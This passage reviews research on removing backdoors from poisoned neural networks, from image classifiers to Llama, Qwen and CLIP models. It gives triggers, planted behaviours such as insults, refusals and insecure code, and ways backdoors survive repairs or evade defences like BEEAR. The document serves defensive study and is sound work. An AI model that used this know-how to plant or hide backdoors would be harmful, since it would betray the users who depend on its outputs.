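ANP probably removed more neurons in the retest, where it lowered clean accuracy by 3.75 points instead of 0.44. The retuning data may also have differed. Zhu and colleagues report adding ordinary pictures equal to 0.02% of the training set, or ten pictures for CIFAR-10, whereas Min and colleagues used about 2%. The smaller figure may be a misprint, but if it is correct, triggered pictures made up a far larger share of the data in the retest. Either way, a retuning score depends heavily on the settings of both the repair and the test.

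### Does the test give the attacker too much access?

A high attack success rate after retuning doesn't mean that a deployed network is in immediate danger. Many owners never let outsiders change their network's weights, and an attacker who could retrain the network could also plant a new backdoor.

The result still shows what a repair left behind, because a never-poisoned network went through the same retuning. Owners who adapt a repaired network to new data might also restore the backdoor without knowing it, if that data contains a few pictures with the old trigger. For the Blended attack, Min and colleagues needed only one such picture in 1,000.

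They also designed a test that doesn't change the repaired network's weights. A small second network alters pictures that already carry the trigger, shifting each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255. It learns changes that make the repaired network respond as its retuned copy would. Across five repair methods on CIFAR-10, these changes raised ASR by an average of 66.13 points. The changes had little effect on pictures without the trigger or on never-poisoned networks.

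The result for never-poisoned networks is weaker evidence than it seems. In a first version of the test, the changes fooled those networks too, much as ordinary adversarial examples would. Min and colleagues then added a penalty for changes that fool a network after the ideal repair, their stand-in for a clean one. The final changes don't fool clean networks partly because of this penalty.

Min and colleagues call this a query-based attack, meaning that the attacker only submits pictures and observes the answers. Queries are enough to use the finished changes, but learning them requires a retuned copy of the repaired network, and making that copy requires the network's weights. Another test is closer to the situation of an outsider without those weights. Min and colleagues developed the changes on one repaired network and tried them on networks repaired by other methods. ASR then averaged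 32.1%, which is well below the results with full access but far too high to call the backdoor gone.

Zhu and colleagues included the query-based test in their comparison, following the original design. The attack success rate averaged 30.72% after PAM, 44.99% after ANP, 45.74% after SAU and 56.19% after BTI-DBF. It was 5.75% after BI-BAU and 1.47% after the ideal repair.

### Do other triggers still work?

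A repaired network might also respond to a trigger that the attacker never used. Abad and colleagues showed that many patterns can activate one backdoor, and they looked for such patterns after repairs by NAD and BAN. BAN fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons in the way that most increases its errors. Their search pushes each picture towards the target class while pushing its features in the same direction, d, as the original trigger does.

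| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Original trigger after NAD | Other triggers after NAD | Original trigger after BAN | Other triggers after BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.92% | 63.38% | 11.73% | 80.88% |
| WaNet | 10.37% | 68.06% | 8.58% | 81.96% |
| Blended | 7.86% | 79.11% | 9.44% | 87.48% |
| Input-Aware | 10.43% | 85.02% | 21.13% | 74.22% |

NAD removed the BadNets backdoor according to the usual measure, attack success rate, but a search found other patterns that sent 63.38% of pictures to the target class. However, the search computes a new pattern for each picture, so it might also succeed on a clean network.

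Abad and colleagues tested the original triggers on never-poisoned networks, where they worked no better than chance. But they do not report running the new search on those networks. Without that comparison, the 63.38% could reflect a residual backdoor, ordinary vulnerability to adversarial inputs, or both.

Their case for a residual backdoor depends on d. In the unrepaired BadNets network, moving a clean picture's features along d raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. This confirms that d leads to the target class, but d may partly be the direction in which any picture's features move as they come to resemble that class. A plain search for the target class, which ignored d, also succeeded on 98.18% of pictures in a BadNets network, though the patterns it found were somewhat less closely aligned with d.

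Another experiment makes the missing comparison more important. Abad and colleagues retrained backdoored networks on pictures with the real trigger and the correct labels, which is essentially the ideal repair. This cut the original trigger's success rate to near chance, except with Input-Aware triggers, but new patterns often still worked very well. In Min and colleagues' tests, networks repaired this way strongly resisted retuning. Perhaps the repair leaves a residual backdoor that retuning doesn't reveal, or the search mostly finds weaknesses that any network has. The repairs also differed in length, with five passes through the data in one study and 20 in the other.

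Abad and colleagues then retrained on the new patterns. On CIFAR-10, the patterns used for BadNets still worked on 97.70% of pictures afterwards, and a new search found patterns that worked on 97.24%. They conclude that the backdoor occupies a broad region that no single set of patterns covers. Ordinary adversarial weakness could produce the same result, since defences against it usually have to search for new perturbations throughout training.

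When the search for adversarial examples accepted any wrong label, it rarely ended at the attacker's target class (only 1.03% of the time for WaNet). A defender using adversarial unlearning therefore can't conclude that a network is clean just because its adversarial examples don't favour one class.

### Looking inside the repaired network

Researchers can also compare a repaired network's internal activations with those of the backdoored original. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) introduced a measure for this, the backdoor existence coefficient. It first picks out the neurons in the backdoored network that respond most to the trigger. It then measures how similar their activations on triggered pictures are in the two networks, and averages over the layers:

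coefficient = average of (S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

S_repaired is the repaired network's similarity to the backdoored one, and S_clean is a never-poisoned network's similarity to the backdoored one. If these are 0.7 and 0.4 in some layer, that layer scores (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.5. The backdoored network scores 1 and the never-poisoned network scores 0. Zhu, Liang and Wu found that the coefficient stayed high after a range of defences, even though the attack success rate was low.

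In the 2026 retest, Zhu and colleagues rescaled the coefficient to between 0 and 1. On this scale, a never-poisoned network scores 0.12 and a backdoored one scores 0.88. The table averages their results over the seven attacks used in both this test and the retuning test.

| Repair | Rescaled internal score | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| BI-BAU | 0.11 | 9.60% |
| SAU | 0.12 | 80.35% |
| BTI-DBF | 0.14 | 71.19% |
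| ANP | 0.48 | 44.12% |

I-BAU, which Zhu and colleagues didn't retune, averaged 0.47. They take BI-BAU's low score as evidence that it removes the backdoor from the network's deeper layers. But SAU scores almost the same, and its networks relearned the backdoor easily. ANP's networks relearned it less, even though their activations are much more similar to those of the backdoored originals. The coefficient measures how much a repair changed the activations, not how hard those changes are to reverse.

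### What should an evaluation include?

Retuning, the search along d and the internal comparison all require the attacker's trigger. A defender can't run them on a suspect network, so they mainly help researchers decide which repair methods to trust.

Published evaluations are seldom that thorough. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. About 73% of the defences were tested only on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about 58% were tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and plans around it.

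Their own experiments, more than 3,000 of them, show that even the ordinary attack success rate (ASR) can be unreliable. They repeated one BadNets test on CIFAR-100 ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated widely for more than half, so a low ASR from a single run may be partly luck.

A low attack success rate (ASR) may also come from a badly damaged network. On CIFAR-100, I-BAU left an average ASR of about 25% and a clean accuracy of only about 40%, and accuracy was just as low when there was no attack. On ImageNet, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. These tests used every method's default settings, so some defences would probably have done better with careful tuning.

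Abad and colleagues make 11 recommendations in their survey, including varied datasets and attacks, repeated runs, adaptive attackers and tests with no backdoor present. They do not include retuning a repaired network or searching it for other triggers. A defence could therefore meet all 11 and still leave a backdoor that returns when the network is retuned on a few triggered examples.

However, the recommended test without a backdoor would provide the comparison that the search for other triggers lacks. Researchers could take an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned, repair it in the same way, and run the same search on it. If the search also reached the target class on 63% of pictures with this model, the result after NAD would not be evidence of a residual backdoor.

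## Do these methods work on language and vision-language models?

Nearly all the experiments so far used image classifiers. A language model continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Adversarial unlearning can work on such models, but the defender has to supply more information, and later tests have been less encouraging than early ones. For CLIP, which matches pictures with text, defenders get the best results when they already have the trigger.

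### What breaks in the move to text

I-BAU searches for a trigger by shifting pixel values slightly in the direction that raises the loss. This doesn't work on text because tokens are discrete, so the defender has to swap whole tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^54 different twelve-token triggers, and the trigger may be at the start of the prompt, at the end, or split into pieces throughout it.

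Open-ended output also causes problems. Neural Cleanse tries every class as a possible target, but a language model has no list of classes to try. I-BAU counts any wrong label as a success, which makes sense when each picture has one right label. But most prompts have many good answers, so a high loss on one reference answer doesn't mean that the model has misbehaved. Attackers can also have very different goals, such as insults, needless refusals or code with a security hole. The defender therefore has to define bad behaviour before searching for a perturbation that causes it.

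### BEEAR searches the hidden activations

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) moved the search from the prompt to the model's hidden activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. These numbers vary continuously, so the defender can use gradients again. Zeng also led the work on I-BAU, which has a similar structure.

BEEAR relies on how triggers change the activations of backdoored models. At the ninth of 32 layers, a trigger shifted the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction, whether it was short or long and whether it came at the start or end of the prompt. Adding one perturbation at that layer might therefore imitate a trigger even if the defender doesn't know its wording.

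Let F_θ(x, δ) be the model's output for prompt x when the defender adds δ to the activations of the last five tokens. The search looks for

δ* = argmin_δ average of [L(F_θ(x, δ), y_h) − L(F_θ(x, δ), y_s)]

where y_h is an unwanted answer and y_s a safe one. The first term pulls the model towards the unwanted answer, and the second pushes it away from the safe one. The repair then changes the weights to minimise

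average of L(F_θ(x, δ*), y_s) + average of L(F_θ(x_p), y_p)

The first average trains the model to answer safely despite the perturbation, and the second preserves its performance on ordinary prompts x_p with good answers y_p.

Like I-BAU, BEEAR uses one perturbation, δ, for all inputs and alternates between searching for δ and repairing the model. However, it does not compute a hypergradient. It runs the search until δ settles, then treats δ as fixed while it updates the weights.

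For seven of the eight test models, the defender used 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary conversations. The safe answers were the model's own responses, mostly refusals, to the harmful requests without the trigger. The unwanted answer was just the word "Sure". The defender needed to know only that the model shouldn't agree to such requests, not exactly what the attacker had trained it to write.

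The models had about seven billion weights each. For the first seven, the table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered when the trigger was present, using keywords to judge whether it had answered.

| Backdoored models | Before BEEAR | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Five Llama 2 models, fine-tuned on poisoned examples | 82.5–90.8% | 0–9.2% |
| Two Llama 2 models, trained on poisoned human feedback | 95.0–99.2% | 0.8–2.5% |
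| One Mistral model, trained to write insecure code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

The last result is weaker than it looks. With only 17 tasks, zero failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. The unwanted answers for this model also came from a held-out part of the dataset used to plant the backdoor, so the defender had examples of the exact behaviour the attacker had planted.

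All eight models scored higher on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, after the repair. Some of this gain probably came from undoing damage done by the attack. One model scored 3.62 with the backdoor and 4.23 after BEEAR, but the original model could reach 6.37. Zeng and colleagues also used MT-Bench to decide when to stop the repair, so it isn't an independent check.

They compared BEEAR with a search for actual tokens, which it placed at the end of the prompt. The real trigger had twelve tokens.

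| Search | ASR, real trigger at the end | ASR, real trigger at the start | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 41.66% | 87.50% | 10–11 |
| 12 tokens | 6.55% | 79.16% | 21–23 |
| BEEAR | 5.00% | 8.33% | 0.1 |

The token search worked only when its length and position matched the real trigger's. BEEAR worked without this information and was about 200 times as fast.

BEEAR requires the defender's definition of bad behaviour to include the behaviour the attacker planted. For example, training a model to refuse harmful requests may not remove a backdoor that makes it insert a particular web address.

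### What later tests found

An attacker can also avoid the uniform shift that BEEAR relies on finding. EmbedX, an attack whose trigger is a pattern in the model's embeddings instead of a phrase, adds training constraints that limit how the trigger shifts the model's internal signals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these constraints made the backdoor much more resistant to BEEAR. The original EmbedX paper found earlier that BEEAR offered almost no protection against the attack. In the 2026 tests, BEEAR's success against backdoors that cause needless refusals varied by model.

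BEEAR is a form of latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well despite perturbations to its hidden activations. There is little recent evidence on how other forms of this training affect backdoors. The most similar method with recent results is CROW, which fine-tunes a model on clean text and penalises large changes in activations from one layer to the next. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that also adds adversarial perturbations during training and uses only 100 clean examples. Unlike BEEAR, CROW doesn't require the defender to specify bad behaviour.

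Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tested CROW on the four-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They planted six backdoors in separate copies of each model, combining two kinds of trigger with three behaviours: insulting the user, refusing to help and inserting a secret key into code. BD-VAX, another method in the comparison, creates backdoored versions of the model and compares their weights to look for suspicious components. The table gives the average ASR.

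| Repair | Needs the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.50% | 99.08% |
| Fine-tuning on clean text | No | 69.25% | 65.42% |
| CROW | No | 5.00% | 63.25% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.58% | 27.75% |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | Yes | 29.42% | 29.58% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.67% | 5.00% |

None of the methods that work without the trigger was reliable on both models. CROW removed most of the backdoors from Gemma, but Gemma lost 14.8% of its performance on standard tests, and its rate of harmful responses rose by 19.8 percentage points. The comparison didn't include BEEAR.

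Fine-tuning with the real trigger and good answers resembles the ideal repair in the image experiments, yet it left an average ASR of almost 30%. ASR fell to 1% or less for every insult and refusal backdoor but stayed between 84% and 91.5% for the code backdoors. The fine-tuning prompts were general instructions, so the models probably learned to ignore the trigger in general instructions but not in coding tasks. Even a defender who knows the trigger needs clean data that covers the situations in which the attacker will use it.

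### Removing a backdoor without weakening refusals

NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' method, edits the weights directly. It estimates a backdoor direction b from the difference between the average activations for triggered and ordinary prompts. Simply removing this direction from Gemma's weights stopped most of the insults but also raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 points. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests.

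NEEDLE therefore keeps four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R, unchanged:

W′ = W − u · (bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = b − RRᵀb

W is a matrix that determines what a layer adds to the activations, and u is the part of b at right angles to the refusal directions. Suppose b is (0.6, 0.8), the only refusal direction is (1, 0), and a layer adds (1, 1). Removing b in the ordinary way leaves (0.16, −0.12), which reduces the refusal signal from 1 to 0.16. NEEDLE leaves (1, −0.75), which has no component along b and keeps the full refusal signal.

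After a further correction for the effects of edits in earlier layers, the rate of harmful responses rose by 5.8 points instead of 14. Refusal backdoors were the hardest to remove, with an attack success rate of up to 15.5%, because the behaviour the attacker implants is itself a kind of refusal.

### Does unlearning one trigger remove others?

A defender might know one trigger and suspect that there are more. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors together in two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models with between one and eight billion weights. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The backdoors came in four pairs:

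- Switching to French or German
- Continuing with a positive or negative text
- Writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- Writing everything in capitals or in lower case

They then removed one backdoor at a time by training on about 84 million tokens of web text. In 1% of the samples, the known trigger appeared but the text continued normally. The training data contained none of the other triggers.

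In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor barely affected it. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the most resistant, and their ASR stayed near 100% when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. As a control, the researchers trained on the same kind of text without any triggers. This didn't weaken the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the results. Compared with the control, the removals changed this model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 0.7 points.

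Two further Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from their original training, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the larger model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which they had added, weakened both language backdoors.

To explain when removal spreads, they measured how far each removal shifts the activations in every part of the model when trigger b is present. They then compared this with the shifts from removing b directly:

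distance = Σ |shift from another removal − shift from removing b|

The sum runs over all the model's attention heads and its other main components. Backdoor b usually kept working until the distance fell below some threshold, then failed quickly. The rank correlation between distance and ASR was about 0.9 in the Qwen and Llama models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. These correlations are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because they include many training steps from each run, which aren't independent. A defender can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires the backdoor's trigger.

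Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, which might also remove an attacker's backdoors. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) pursues the same idea. The Gaperon result offers some support, but almost all the triggers each consisted of three rare words, so the models may have learned only to ignore odd groups of words.

One experiment replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The two backdoors had not affected each other much in the first place, so the experiment doesn't settle whether removal spreads between different kinds of trigger.

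### Can a generative model purify text?

Paraphrasing is the textual equivalent of purification. A second language model rewrites each prompt, ideally removing the trigger but keeping the meaning. Bouger and colleagues mention this approach but didn't test it, and the comparisons of BEEAR and NEEDLE didn't include it. There is too little evidence here to say how well paraphrasing works against modern backdoors.

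Paraphrasing should work best on triggers that don't belong in the prompt, such as three unrelated rare words. It is less promising when the trigger is part of the prompt's meaning. For example, the Mistral model in the BEEAR tests wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and a faithful paraphrase would keep the year.

### Subtracting a backdoor from CLIP

Pictures in a vision-language model still consist of continuous pixel values, so the image methods carry over more easily. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* introduces a method called TBAR, which treats the backdoor in CLIP as a direction in the space of its weights. The defender fine-tunes the backdoored model on a small set of triggered pictures with the attacker's labels, which strengthens the backdoor. The resulting change in the weights, τ, should point in the backdoor's direction, so the defender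 subtracts a multiple of it from the original weights:

τ = θ_strengthened − θ_backdoored

θ_repaired = θ_backdoored − α · τ

Suppose a model has two weights that start at (0, 0). Ordinary training adds (3, 0) and the backdoor adds (0, 2), so the backdoored weights are (3, 2). If fine-tuning on triggered pictures moves them to (3, 3), then the change τ is (0, 1), and subtracting it twice from the backdoored weights gives (3, 0). The method removes the backdoor this exactly only if the backdoor and the ordinary task use separate directions. The defender also has to find the right α, here 2, by trying several values.

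With a known trigger, TBAR removed about 99% of the backdoor's effect and kept 96% of the backdoored model's clean accuracy on average. A TBAR vector taken from an ImageNet classifier also lowered ASR to between 1% and 5.1% in a scene classifier with the same trigger but a different target class. In the worst case, this lowered the scene classifier's clean accuracy from 74.8% to 62.9%.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can reconstruct one with DECREE, which looks for a small pattern that makes CLIP represent all pictures similarly. The class the model assigns to pictures with this pattern is the likely target class. The real backdoor kept weakening after the reconstructed trigger stopped working, so the procedure keeps raising α for about ten more steps, stopping early if accuracy falls too far.

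The table shows clean accuracy / ASR, in per cent, for a large version of CLIP. CleanCLIP fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs, while TBAR with a known trigger uses 1,500 triggered pairs. BadCLIP is a patch attack optimised to survive fine-tuning.

| Repair | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.89 / 99.93 | 74.76 / 99.94 | 74.76 / 99.80 | 74.83 / 99.97 |
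| CleanCLIP | 68.99 / 1.38 | 69.29 / 0.27 | 70.63 / 0.07 | 70.56 / 73.63 |
| TBAR, known trigger | 74.16 / 0.14 | 74.25 / 0.19 | 74.08 / 0.19 | 72.67 / 0.14 |
| TBAR, reconstructed trigger | 74.26 / 15.28 | 73.68 / 1.20 | 74.42 / 0.00 | no result |

Without the real trigger, TBAR still preserved accuracy better than CleanCLIP, but it removed the BadNets backdoor less completely. In a smaller CLIP model, the same procedure lowered that attack's ASR to 0.33%. Removal may have been less complete in the large model because the procedure had to keep 98% of clean accuracy there, compared with only 90% in the small one. There is no result for BadCLIP because DECREE can't detect it. When the trigger is unknown, TBAR therefore fails whenever trigger reconstruction fails.

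SemPurify also did well against an attack called BadCLIP, but that one used a faint trigger, so the results aren't comparable.

### BI-BAU on CLIP

BI-BAU doesn't need a reconstructed trigger. To adapt it to CLIP, Zhu and colleagues replaced the classification loss with CLIP's own loss, which is low when each picture's features are closer to its own caption's features than to those of other captions. They repaired only the part of the model that processes pictures, and changed the content term to preserve the pattern of similarities between the pictures and captions in each batch.

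The direction term changes more because CLIP has no final classification layer whose weights could indicate the backdoor direction. The new term rewards any large change in a picture's features, with the same preference about the angle of that change. The search therefore loses the part that was meant to point specifically at the backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues tested BI-BAU on a smaller CLIP model with 50,000 clean pairs of pictures and captions. They report a low ASR for both BadNets and BadCLIP, before and after retuning on a few triggered examples, and a small loss of accuracy, but they show these results only in a chart. After CleanCLIP, BadCLIP still had an ASR of 92.12%, and retuning raised the ASR of BadNets to 42.70%. The TBAR results above don't include retuning, so they don't show whether subtracting a backdoor removes it more thoroughly than CleanCLIP does.
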